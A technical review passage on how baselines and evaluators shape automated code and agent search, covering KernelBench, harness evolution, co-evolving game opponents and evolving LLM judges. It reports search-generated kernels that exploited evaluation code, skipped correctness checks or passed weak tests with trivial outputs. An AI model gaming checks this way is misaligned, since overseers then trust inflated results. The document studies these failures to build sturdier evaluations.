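The 26-circle record is a *threshold*, because people accept a new packing as a discovery only if its sum of radii is higher. For GPU kernels, the baseline's speed is usually a *divisor*. If a reference program takes $b$ milliseconds and the candidate takes $t$, the score is the speedup $b/t$. In games, the baseline is an *opponent*, so the score depends on how the opponent plays as well as on the candidate.

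On a single task, measuring speedup against a stronger baseline lowers every score but doesn't change the ranking. A kernel that takes 2 ms is twice as fast as one that takes 4 ms, whether the baseline takes 20 ms (speedups of 10 and 5) or 3 ms (1.5 and 0.75). A search that always builds on the top scorer therefore makes the same choices with either baseline. The stronger baseline matters only as a threshold, since both kernels beat the 20 ms baseline but only the 2 ms kernel beats the 3 ms one.

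When scores are divided by a baseline and combined across several tasks, a stronger baseline can reverse the ranking. Suppose candidate X takes 1 ms on one task and 10 ms on another, while candidate Y takes 2 ms and 5 ms.

| Baseline times | Speedups of X | Speedups of Y | Mean, X | Mean, Y | Geometric mean, X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 ms | 20 and 1 | 10 and 2 | **10.5** | 6 | 4.47 |
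| 1.5 and 10 ms | 1.5 and 1 | 0.75 and 2 | 1.25 | **1.375** | 1.22 |

Neither candidate has changed, but the lead has passed from X to Y. In the mean speedup over $n$ tasks,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{b_i}{t_i},$$

each baseline time $b_i$ acts as a weight on its task. With the first pair of baselines, X would gain 10 points by halving its time on the first task and only 0.5 by halving its time on the second. A search guided by this score would work almost entirely on the task with the slowest reference.

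The geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the speedups, avoids this. When it compares two candidates, the baselines cancel:

$$\frac{G_X}{G_Y} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{b_i/t_i^X}{b_i/t_i^Y}\right)^{1/n} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{t_i^Y}{t_i^X}\right)^{1/n}.$$

X and Y tie under any baseline because $1 \times 10 = 2 \times 5$. But the baselines cancel only if both candidates have an unadjusted score on every task. METR, for example, counts a speedup below 1 as 1 in its kernel evaluation, since a user would keep the reference program. With the second pair of baselines, that rule raises Y's geometric mean to 1.41 and leaves X at 1.22. Leaving out the tasks that a candidate fails can also make the comparison depend on the baselines.

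Counting the tasks on which a candidate beats the baseline can give another ranking. With the first pair, Y beats both references, while X beats one and ties the other, so Y ranks higher by this count even though X has the higher mean speedup.

### Fake speedups and wasteful references

KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, shows how much these choices matter. Its 250 main tasks fall into three levels: single operations, short chains of operations, and whole neural networks. Each task comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the candidate has to produce the same output faster.

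In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an evolutionary search that translates PyTorch code into GPU kernels and then speeds them up. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported speedups of up to 381×, with a median of 1.34× over all 250 tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2025) recounted that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels, and that some turned out to be bogus. An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases.

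A stronger baseline would not have fixed this. With a reference twice as fast, the bogus kernel's measured speedup would fall from 381× to about 190×, but it would still rank first on its task.

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published the same month, removed 45 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, including some on which even a legitimate kernel could show a meaningless speedup. One such type computes the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns $n$ numbers into $n$ positive shares that add up to 1, so the mean is always $1/n$. A kernel that returns $1/n$ without reading its input is always correct, and its speedup measures only how much needless work the reference does. The 45 also included tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, which a kernel that returned only zeros could pass because KernelBench tolerated errors of 0.01.

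In Sakana AI's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the search on the 200 tasks in the first two levels. The average speedup was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when they left out the tasks they considered contaminated. This was a new run, so it doesn't show what the February results would have been after correction. Their own benchmark, robust-kbench, tests kernels with several input shapes and starting states, but still uses ordinary PyTorch as the reference.

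The project page for *The AI CUDA Engineer* still gives the original 381× figure without a correction, but Sakana AI has replaced its announcement with the abstract of the later paper.

KernelBench's maintainers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab have also revised the tasks. *KernelBench v0.1* repairs most of the tasks METR had objected to, keeps some unusual operations because they occur in real models, and makes many tasks larger. The reference for ReLU, a simple operation, now takes 6.97 ms instead of 0.013 ms. At the old size, the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide the difference between a good kernel and a poor one.

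The same revision recommends comparing results with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and an H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second in the number format used. The multiplication therefore needs at least 0.138 ms, and a faster result is probably an error or an exploit. Unlike a PyTorch reference, this limit doesn't change when someone improves the software. But it assumes the kernel must do all the arithmetic, so a legitimate shortcut, like the one Luo and colleagues found for short sequences, could beat it.

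### Which version of PyTorch to beat

Even without exploits or wasteful tasks, people have to decide how fast the reference should run. Recent NVIDIA chips multiply matrices much faster if they round the inputs to a coarser format called TF32, and one line of PyTorch code turns this on. KernelBench left it off, so a candidate could turn it on, call NVIDIA's own matrix library, and seem to achieve a large speedup.

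*KernelBench-Verified* made the PyTorch reference faster by turning on TF32, and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. The geometric mean speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. The two changes affected mostly different tasks. On chains of operations, where matrix multiplication takes up much of the time, the faster reference alone cut the speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85×. On single operations, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37× to 1.17×, partly by catching a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the kernel had passed the original tests, which contained only positive numbers.

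The faster reference should hardly affect how the seven models rank, since their scores are geometric means. It matters because people treat 1× as the point where a model beats PyTorch. Whether a model reaches 1× also depends on the number format. When *KernelBench-Verified* repeated the test in BF16, a format for which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware, GPT-5.5 reached 1.63× on the chains of operations. Each model had only five independent attempts per task and no feedback, so a search might have done better.

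The other choice is between plain and compiled PyTorch. Plain, or "eager", PyTorch runs one operation at a time, while the built-in command torch.compile first analyses the whole program and merges operations where it can. METR points out that the original KernelBench results implied a smaller speedup than users could get from torch.compile. *KernelBench-Verified* still kept the plain version because compilation fails on some programs, the aim was to correct the existing protocol, and beating plain PyTorch is a different question from beating its compiler.

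The choice of reference can affect both the size of the reported speedup and which changes count as improvements. *EGG* (2026) reports an average speedup of 2.13× over plain PyTorch and 1.60× over the compiled version. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) notes that trivial changes can slightly beat plain PyTorch but typically don't beat compiled code.

*KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) measured speedups against compiled PyTorch on all 250 tasks and reported geometric means of 1.40×, 1.15× and 1.07× on the three levels. Only 70 tasks improved by more than 3%, and they account for nearly all of the gain. On the first level, 36 tasks had a geometric mean of 2.54×. If the other 64 had stayed at exactly 1×, the mean for the level would be $2.54^{0.36} \approx 1.40$, matching the reported figure. Some of the gains came from less precise arithmetic or from algebraic simplification of particular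 tasks, so a compiled baseline doesn't remove the earlier problems by itself.

Researchers have not settled on one reference. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) still uses plain PyTorch as both threshold and divisor, although its older V100 chips have no TF32 mode, so that setting cannot affect the comparison. For a search whose kernels people intend to use, the sensible reference is the fastest version a user could get without the search. This could be compiled PyTorch where compilation works and plain PyTorch elsewhere, with the same number format as the candidate. Publishing the raw times would also let readers recompute the scores against any other reference.

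### The same compute spent on repeated attempts

A search can beat a strong reference solution and still be a poor use of compute. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines this for systems that evolve an agent's *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around the LLM. Each candidate is a harness, scored by how many tasks an agent solves with it. The paper compares these searches with letting the agent attempt each task several times, using the same compute and feedback. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier studies had not made this comparison.

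The comparison used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three LLMs and a budget of five rounds or attempts per task. In *parallel sampling*, the agent made five independent attempts with the original harness. In *sequential refinement*, each attempt drew on a summary of the previous one. *Harness evolution* used the five rounds to improve one harness for all tasks, while *harness scaling* revised the harness separately for each task.

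| Average over three models (%) | No tests available | Tests available, one attempt with the final harness | Tests available, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | – | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | – | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | – | 85.6 |

Extra attempts can explain the whole gain from harness evolution when tests are available. Harness evolution scores 79.0%, against 67.6% for a single attempt, but five attempts with the unchanged harness reach 82.0%. The evolved harness adds only about two points when it is limited to a single attempt, which is the fairest measure of it.

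An evolved harness could still justify the search if it helped on new tasks, because people could reuse it without searching again. Wang and colleagues checked this by evolving a harness on 45 tasks, choosing the best version on 10 more and testing it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Each of the 34 tasks accounts for almost three points of a run's score, so this result rules out a large general improvement but not a small one.

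Long games gave a different result. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules by playing, harness scaling scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with 43.3 and 21.1 for sequential refinement under the same budget. On five games from EdgeBench, the gains were 6.4 and 3.9 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that harnesses matter more in these games because they are unfamiliar, give detailed feedback and leave plenty of room for improvement. These results support adapting a harness to one game, but they don't show that an evolved harness carries over to others. The game experiments also left out parallel sampling.

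### Baselines that rise with the search

The baselines described so far are fixed during the search. A search can also compare each candidate with its own best result to date, so the baseline rises automatically. This works only if each new baseline is at least as good as the old one. KernelOPT has a mode that replaces parts of a program one at a time and compares each new version with the current one. To allow for noise, it accepts a replacement that makes the program up to 3% slower. Ten such replacements could make the program $1.03^{10} \approx 1.34$ times as slow, even though each one passed. A search with a moving baseline therefore needs a fixed one too. To limit the slowdown, Poddar and colleagues compare the final program with the original compiled version and go back to that version if the new one is clearly slower.

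The tests can also become harder during the search. In *competitive co-evolution*, a population of candidates and a population of tests or opponents earn points at each other's expense. The classic example is Hillis's 1990 work, in which sorting networks evolved together with the inputs that tested them. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. The networks earn points by sorting the test inputs correctly, and the inputs earn points when networks fail to sort them.

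Evolving the tests can help because random tests can miss rare failures. A network with 16 inputs sorts every input correctly if it sorts all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ sequences of zeros and ones. If it fails on only 10 of them, it still has a 98.5% chance of passing 100 random tests. An evolving set of tests can concentrate on those 10. In this problem, people can also check the final network on all 65,536 sequences, which gives a result that doesn't depend on the evolving tests.

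Games rarely allow such a check. FAMOU, a recent system that applies co-evolution to programs written by an LLM, plays a maritime version of capture the flag with three boats on each side. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, started it from four handwritten programs and ran it for 400 iterations. A candidate's score is a weighted average of its results against a pool of opponents,

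$$F(c) = \sum_i w_i \, m(c, o_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $m(c, o_i)$ is its win rate, or a measure of the points it scores, against opponent $o_i$. Whenever the search finds a new champion, FAMOU does three things:

- It adds the champion to the pool, so later candidates also have to play it.
- It doubles the weight of the opponent that the champion finds hardest and shrinks the other weights to compensate.
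- It checks the champion in 20 games against each opponent, where ordinary candidates play only three.

The extra games matter because a win rate from three games is unreliable. If a program wins half its games against an opponent in the long run, its measured win rate is typically off by about 29 percentage points after three games and 11 after 20. In preliminary tests, the scores from three games had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with those from longer series. In a co-evolving search, the error also lasts, because a candidate that becomes champion by luck stays in the pool as an opponent.

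Li, Ge and colleagues compared FAMOU with the evolutionary systems ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which used a fixed pool of opponents. The final test included five opponents from the original pool and five that none of the searches had used. The averages below are from three runs per system with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the LLM that worked best.

| Win rate (%) | Opponents used in the search | Unseen opponents |
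|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3 | 61.7 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0 | 34.2 |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8 | 31.2 |

ShinkaEvolve was slightly better than FAMOU against familiar opponents and much worse against new ones. A FAMOU program also came first in the hardware round-robin of an international competition and third in simulation. These results are useful evidence because the program's developers didn't choose the opponents.

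It is less clear that adding champions to the pool caused the improvement. All systems had the same number of iterations, but FAMOU used more compute for its extra games, so the comparison has the same gap that Wang and colleagues criticised in harness evolution. The experiments that removed one mechanism at a time don't settle this either. With the other LLM, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the full system had a combined score of 0.521, compared with 0.450 without new champions in the pool and 0.385 without the longer series. Each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the full system with the same LLM had a standard deviation of 0.108. Li, Ge and colleagues call these results suggestive. The results support reliable scoring as an explanation at least as much as co-evolution.

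### Cycling, opponents that are too strong, and specialisation

Strategies in a game can beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. A search that tests candidates only against the current champion can go from A to C to B and back to A. The score chart shows a 90% win rate at every step, even though the search has made no progress.

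The usual remedy is an archive of past opponents. Suppose a new strategy D beats each of the three in 60% of games. If A is the only opponent, C scores 90% and D scores 60%, so the search chooses C. Against an archive of all three, C wins 50% on average, counting games against itself as even, and the search chooses D. Each evaluation requires more games as the archive grows. FAMOU found ten champions in one setting, and adding ten opponents to a pool of five would triple the number of games. Playing a random sample of the archive requires fewer games but adds noise. The average score can also fall when harder opponents join the archive, even if the candidates are getting better, so it isn't a fixed scale. Testing against fixed opponents outside the search, like FAMOU's five unseen ones, can show whether the candidates are really improving.

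An opponent can also be too strong to be useful. If every candidate loses every game, they all score zero, so the scores don't distinguish them. FAMOU doubles the hardest opponent's weight, which could make this worse when no candidate beats that opponent. One remedy is to give partial credit, as FAMOU can by counting points scored instead of wins. Another is to give more weight to opponents that beat some candidates and lose to others. For example, an opponent's weight could be proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of current candidates that beat it. This weight is zero when all candidates win or all lose, and highest when half of them win.

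A candidate that wins a rare victory over a strong opponent is also worth keeping. Rosin and Belew's *competitive fitness sharing*, from 1997, divides the credit for each opponent among all the candidates that beat it. If one candidate in 100 beats an opponent, it gets the full point, and if all 100 do, each gets 0.01. A candidate with one unusual strength can then survive long enough for the search to build on that strength, even if its average result is poor.

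The remaining failure is specialisation, where candidates learn the weaknesses of particular opponents instead of playing better in general. Specialisation would explain ShinkaEvolve's drop from 78.0% to 34.2%. A varied pool of opponents makes it harder, and testing against held-out opponents reveals it.

FAMOU's weights could reintroduce the problem in a growing pool. If five opponents start with a weight of 0.2 each, doubling the same one twice gives it 0.8, so the search mostly optimises against that opponent. A third doubling would give it 1.6 and make the other weights negative, which would reward candidates for losing to the other opponents. Capping the weight of any single opponent well below one half would prevent both outcomes.

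## Keeping scores comparable when the evaluator changes

Any revision of the evaluator can lower scores even as the candidates improve, as adding harder opponents can in FAMOU. The archive then contains scores from both the old and new evaluators, so a difference between an old score and a new one may come from the candidates, the revision, or both.

### Two candidates under two evaluators

Suppose that people add a criterion halfway through a search. The best candidate before the revision scored 0.80 and the best one after it scores 0.70, so the search seems to have gone backwards. To find out whether it has, people can run both candidates through both evaluators:

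| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old candidate | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| New candidate | 0.86 | **0.70** |

The archive normally contains only the two bold scores. With all four, it is clear that the new candidate is better, by 0.06 under the old evaluator and 0.10 under the new one. The apparent decline came from the revision:

$$0.70 - 0.80 = \underbrace{(0.70 - 0.60)}_{\text{candidate}} + \underbrace{(0.60 - 0.80)}_{\text{evaluator}} = 0.10 - 0.20.$$

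Calculating the change through the other corner of the table gives $0.06 - 0.16$ instead. Both splits are valid, so the revision has no single effect to subtract from every score. An easier evaluator instead creates apparent gains, as when Kim and colleagues' rubric revisions raised the scores of unchanged essays.

The new candidate's gain over the old one is a stricter test of improvement when measured under the old evaluator than under the new one. The search picked the new candidate for its high score under the new evaluator, so that score probably includes some luck or exploitation. Under the old evaluator, the old candidate has this advantage.

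The old and new evaluators can also rank candidates differently. In the 26-circle problem, for example, an overlap tolerance of 0.0001 lets a candidate inflate its score by 0.0013. A packing without overlaps scores 2.6350, and a slightly worse one with inflated radii scores 2.6358. After a patch that shrinks overlapping circles before scoring, the first still scores 2.6350 and the second drops to 2.6345. Here people know why the order changed and can trust the new evaluator. If the revision had changed the weights in a rubric instead, the four scores alone wouldn't show which order was right.

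Mixed scores also mislead the search. In the first example, the old candidate's 0.80 outranks the new one's 0.70, so the search would keep building on the worse candidate. The reliable remedy is to rescore the old candidates. Subtracting a fixed amount from their scores doesn't work in general, because the revision lowered one candidate's score by 0.20 and the other's by 0.16. Rescoring is easy for circle packings, which each take a fraction of a second to score. When each score requires an LLM to read a whole paper, people have to decide which old scores to discard and which candidates to rescore first.

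### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives a full procedure for keeping scores comparable when the evaluator changes. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. Later systems replaced the proof with a search over an archive of tested programs. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do too.

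Each candidate in this system is a workspace of code with three kinds of agent. Task agents do the work, such as writing software or papers. LLM judges, such as a code reviewer or a proof grader, assess that work. A meta-agent edits the workspace to create new candidates, so the search can improve the judges as well as the task agents. The code that runs and records the evaluations stays fixed.

A run proceeds as follows:

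1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one judge for each kind of work that needs one. That judge grades every candidate's work until the epoch ends, much as Reward Engine freezes its evaluator during a round of work.
2. The search creates new workspaces, and their judges become challengers. The system scores the challengers on an anchor, such as papers with known acceptance decisions.
3. At the end of the epoch, called a checkpoint, the system compares the frozen judge with the challengers on the anchor. The best one takes over, and a tie leaves the current judge in place.
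4. If a new judge takes over, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and recalculates any averages that included those scores.
5. The new judge grades an old candidate's work only when the search returns to that candidate. It can usually grade stored papers, proofs or patches, so the task agent doesn't have to repeat the work.

The comparison in the third step uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. If a judge has been right on $S$ anchor items and wrong on $F$, its estimate is the 5th percentile of the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)$, which describes how plausible each level of accuracy is given that record. A short lucky record is therefore not enough to displace a well-tested judge. For example, a judge with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 gets about 0.64, while one with 85 out of 100 gets about 0.78.

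Erasure depends on good records. Each score comes with a list of the judges that affected it, whether by grading the work or by helping to choose what the candidate was tested on. When a new code reviewer takes over, the system treats its data like this:

| Data | Depends on the old reviewer? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A coder's patch passed the benchmark's tests | no | kept |
| The old reviewer accepted the patch | yes | erased |
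| A challenger's accuracy on the anchor | no | kept |
| The patch itself | not a score | kept for the new reviewer |

Coders' test results and judges' anchor results remain comparable throughout a run. Paper writers and provers are evaluated only by judges, which change during the run. Iacob and colleagues therefore select the best writer or prover within each epoch and compare these winners afterwards using a fixed panel of judges. On the system's own score charts, the best score can drop when the judge changes and then climb again, even if no candidate has become worse.

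### The cost of a mistaken replacement

The system could replace a good judge with a worse one because its accuracy estimates are uncertain. Let $Q(e)$ be the accuracy of judge $e$ on the whole anchor, and suppose that the estimate $\hat Q(e)$ is within $\eta$ of $Q(e)$ for every judge in the comparison. The system picks the judge with the highest estimate, $e_{\text{new}}$. If $e_{\text{best}}$ is the judge with the highest true accuracy, then

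$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge \hat Q(e_{\text{new}}) - \eta \ge \hat Q(e_{\text{best}}) - \eta \ge Q(e_{\text{best}}) - 2\eta.$$

The current judge, $e_{\text{old}}$, is included in the comparison, so $Q(e_{\text{best}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}})$ and the replacement is at most $2\eta$ less accurate than the current judge. For example, with $\eta = 0.03$, the current judge might have a true accuracy of 0.80 and an estimated accuracy of 0.77, while a challenger has a true accuracy of 0.75 and an estimate of 0.78. The system would switch to the challenger and lose 0.05 in true accuracy, which is within the limit of 0.06.

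Losses can add up over several replacements, and $\eta$ can be large. The system considers judges with as few as five anchor results. A perfect judge that has graded five items correctly gets an estimate of only 0.61, which is off by 0.39, so the bound is of little use until every judge in the comparison has graded many items. If the system tested every judge on the whole anchor, $\eta$ would be zero and each replacement would raise accuracy on the anchor. The new judge could still do worse on the candidates' work, which may look quite different from the anchor.

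### The cost of rescoring

Rescoring could use up most of the budget if judges changed often. At a checkpoint after $c$ evaluations, the system has at most $c$ old scores to replace. Iacob and colleagues space the checkpoints so that each comes after $\rho$ times as many evaluations as the previous one, where $\rho > 1$. For a budget of $B$ evaluations, the total number of scores to replace is then at most

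$$\frac{\rho B}{\rho - 1}.$$

With $\rho = 2$ and $B = 1{,}024$, the limit is 2,048 score replacements. The checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 evaluations, which add up to 2,047. A checkpoint after every 64 evaluations would allow up to 8,704 replacements, and one after every evaluation up to 524,800. The actual number should be lower, since the search never returns to some candidates. The savings matter because scoring candidates for selection took 65–69% of the tokens in three of the main runs.

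The schedule makes the last epochs very long. In the example, the judge chosen after 512 evaluations stays in place until the end of the run. In a July 2026 blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues present this as an advantage because later, better judges guide more of the search. But a poor choice at that checkpoint also affects half the run.

The theory treats each epoch as an ordinary search with a fixed evaluator, so the judge must stay the same throughout the epoch. A company could break that assumption by updating the model behind the judge mid-epoch. The best writer of one epoch is also not guaranteed to be better than the best writer of the previous one.

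### Results on coding tasks

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with HGM-H, a similar search in which the evaluator stays fixed. They held out 28 of the 113 long programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark as a test set. In both searches, the coder used GPT-6 Astra with low reasoning effort.

| Held-out tasks solved (%) | Red Queen coder | HGM-H coder | GPT-6 Astra in a standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
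| Low effort | 82.1 | 75.0 | 68.8 |
| Medium effort | 85.7 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| High effort | 85.7 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

The Red Queen coder solved two more of the 28 tasks than the HGM-H coder at low and medium effort, and one more at high effort. Iacob and colleagues give no intervals for these figures. At low effort, the standard Wilson method gives 95% intervals of about 64–92% for the Red Queen coder and 57–87% for the HGM-H coder. These intervals overlap and each system ran only one search, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The Red Queen search also used more tokens before it created its best coder (587 million, compared with 429 million for HGM-H), although HGM-H found nothing better when it continued to 2.5 billion.

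On Polyglot, a set of shorter programming exercises, the Red Queen coder solved 119 of 166 held-out tasks (71.7%) and HGM-H solved 116 (69.9%). The Red Queen search needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens to reach its best coders. That saving is more notable than the three extra tasks, but both results come from a single run of each system.

A third experiment changed the tests instead of a judge. The candidates wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the search gradually added tests with obstacles while keeping the original ones. The held-out test measured how high the robot could raise its body in a jump. Across five searches of each kind, the average was 0.365 metres with changing tests (standard deviation 0.053) and 0.306 metres with fixed ones (standard deviation 0.128). The selected candidate produced a jumping robot in all five searches with changing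 tests and in three of the five with fixed ones. This suggests a benefit, though five searches of each kind are few. Because the search kept the original walking tests, people can also use them to compare candidates from any stage of the run.

### The last code reviewer

The DeepSWE run changed its code reviewer 11 times. To see whether this improved the reviews, Iacob and colleagues compared the reviewers' verdicts with the benchmark's test results. The comparison used 337 patches that both the last reviewer and its predecessors had judged, so only the reviewer differed.

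| On the same 337 patches | Earlier reviewers | Last reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Failing patches accepted | 85% | 19% |
| Passing patches accepted | 89% | 47% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of passing patches accepted and the share of failing patches rejected, so guessing gives 0.5. The last reviewer is better overall and rejects far more failing patches, but it also rejects more than half of the correct ones. The 95% interval for the drop in accepted failures is wide, from 12 to 80 percentage points. In this run, a correct patch that the reviewer rejected could still get credit from the benchmark's tests, but so many false rejections would be a serious problem in a search where the reviewer was the only judge.

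The timing makes it hard to attribute the coding result to the reviewer. The search created its best coder after only three of the 11 replacements, when the reviewers still accepted nearly every patch and, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge, gave the search almost no signal. Scores on the anchor rose at each of those three replacements, from 0.03 to 0.22, so a higher anchor score didn't yet mean that the reviews were useful.

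Work on the reviewer may also have improved the coder directly, because about 83% of the accepted code changes in this run affected code that the two shared, or the code of both. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from chance.

### Results on papers and proofs

For paper writing, each system's best writer produced 100 papers, which four LLM reviewers accepted or rejected. One of the four came from the Red Queen search, so the last column excludes that reviewer.

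| Writer | Search tokens | Accepted by the panel (%) | Accepted by the other three reviewers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGM-H | 42.5 million | 21.8 ± 4.0 | 25.7 |
| Red Queen, similar budget | 44.6 million | 38.8 ± 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Red Queen, best found | 221.8 million | 40.5 ± 4.8 | 43.7 |

The advantage over HGM-H is large and doesn't depend on the system's own reviewer. The intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they treat 400 verdicts as independent although all four reviewers graded the same 100 papers. Using five times as many tokens added only 1.7 points, which is within the uncertainty.

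It is less clear that the papers are better. No human expert judged them, and the share of the best writer's papers that reviewers accepted ranged from 5% for the strictest reviewer to 86% for the most lenient.

The gains in proof writing are much smaller. Three LLM graders, one of them from the Red Queen search, marked proofs of 20 Olympiad problems on a scale from 0 to 7. The uncertainties in this table are standard errors.

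| Prover | Mean score | Mean without the Red Queen grader | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed system (IMO25) | 4.07 ± 0.42 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| HGM-H | 3.73 ± 0.43 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best on average across all roles | 3.73 ± 0.43 | 3.63 | 45.0% |
| Red Queen, best at proofs | 4.33 ± 0.41 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

One Red Queen prover only matched HGM-H, despite using more search tokens. The other had the highest mean score, but its lead over the hand-designed system disappears without the grader that evolved alongside it, and it earned full marks less often. In a blog post written before the DeepSWE experiment, Iacob and colleagues call the proof-writing wins narrow and describe their results as early and from short runs.

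A separate experiment tested the method's parts on proofs. The full method's prover scored 3.60 out of 7 (95% interval 2.55 to 4.67). In a version where judges could evolve but never replaced the one guiding the search, the prover scored 3.05 (2.11 to 4.04). The full method's best grader agreed with human marks 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the other version's best grader. Both differences favour the full method, but the score intervals overlap heavily.

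### Testing the erasure rule

Iacob and colleagues also ran a version that replaced judges but kept the old scores. After each replacement, the candidates' ranking stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. When they erased the old scores, the ranking changed substantially and didn't return to the old order.

Simple averaging explains the difference. Suppose that candidate A has 200 verdicts from the old judge, 80% of them favourable, and B has 200 with 70% favourable. The new judge then gives 20 verdicts on each and favours A in 40% of them and B in 80%. Pooling all the verdicts gives

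$$A: \frac{160 + 8}{220} = 76\%, \qquad B: \frac{140 + 16}{220} = 71\%.$$

A still leads, although the new judge clearly rates B higher. B would need many more new verdicts to overtake A, and the search might not collect them while A ranked higher.

This shows that erasure gives the new judge more influence, which is useful only if the new judge is better. The evidence that erasure improves the final result is weak. In the paper-writing experiment, the best reviewer was 95.0% (± 10.3) accurate on the anchor with erasure and 92.9% (± 10.8) without it. The benefit of replacing judges at all is clearer. When the same reviewer stayed for the whole run, the best reviewer's accuracy was 78.2% (± 4.4), and scoring clearly saturated, with all 75 of the writer's validation papers accepted by the end.

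### Papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted

A new judge can share its predecessor's weaknesses, particularly if the anchor doesn't test for them. The paper reviewer from the HGM-H search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The anchor contained only human-written papers, so it couldn't reveal this bias.

Iacob and colleagues dealt with it by turning the old reviewer's decisions into new tests. When a reviewer loses its place, the AI-written papers it accepted form a pool, and later challengers earn credit for rejecting them. A challenger's score is

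$$Q_P(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_+(e) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,p_-(e) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,r_P(e),$$

where $p_+$ is its accuracy on anchor papers that deserved acceptance, $p_-$ its accuracy on those that deserved rejection, and $r_P$ the share of the pool it rejects. A reviewer that rejected everything would score only 0.5, because it would lose all the credit for $p_+$.

The reviewer selected this way accepted 29–31% of the AI-written papers and 32% of the human-written papers in the held-out test. It judged 80% of the human-written papers correctly, compared with 88% for the HGM-H reviewer. Half of the human-written papers had actually been accepted, so the new reviewer is too strict with them.

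Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody checked that. The method also assumes that every paper in the pool deserved rejection. If the old reviewer had accepted a good AI-written paper, the new reviewer would get credit for wrongly rejecting it.

Because the pool changes with each replacement, $Q_P$ has the same comparability problem as any other revised score. If the new pool can change any judge's score by at most $\delta$, the guarantee allows an apparent loss of $2\eta + \delta$ instead of $2\eta$. The pool carries a quarter of the weight, so $\delta$ can't exceed 0.25. The anchor terms don't change, so people can still use them to compare reviewers from different epochs.

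### Janus: cheap scores that never become permanent

*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using revised evaluators only to decide what to test next. It is designed for tasks where a full evaluation takes a lot of compute, such as simulating how a battery ages under fast charging. The full evaluator never changes. An LLM writes proxies, which are short programs that predict the full evaluator's result using less compute and have parameters fitted to past results.

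New candidates wait in a pool with provisional scores from the proxies. Whenever a batch of full results arrives, Janus refits the proxies, selects which to use, and rescores the waiting candidates. It then sends the most promising ones for full evaluation, along with an occasional candidate that no proxy has ranked, in case all the proxies share a mistake. A candidate can become a parent only after a full evaluation. An outdated proxy score can therefore waste a full evaluation or delay a good candidate, but it can't stay in the archive as a real result.

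Liu and colleagues use fluorescent proteins to show why the proxies need updating. As the search moved away from the proteins used to fit a fixed proxy, the predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

They tested Janus on five design tasks, with three runs each, against a baseline that used only the full evaluator, with no proxies. Janus needed 59.1% fewer full evaluations on average to reach 99% of the baseline's final improvement. The reduction ranged from 16.7% for an optical device (40 evaluations instead of 48) to 82.8% for an inventory problem (5 instead of 29).

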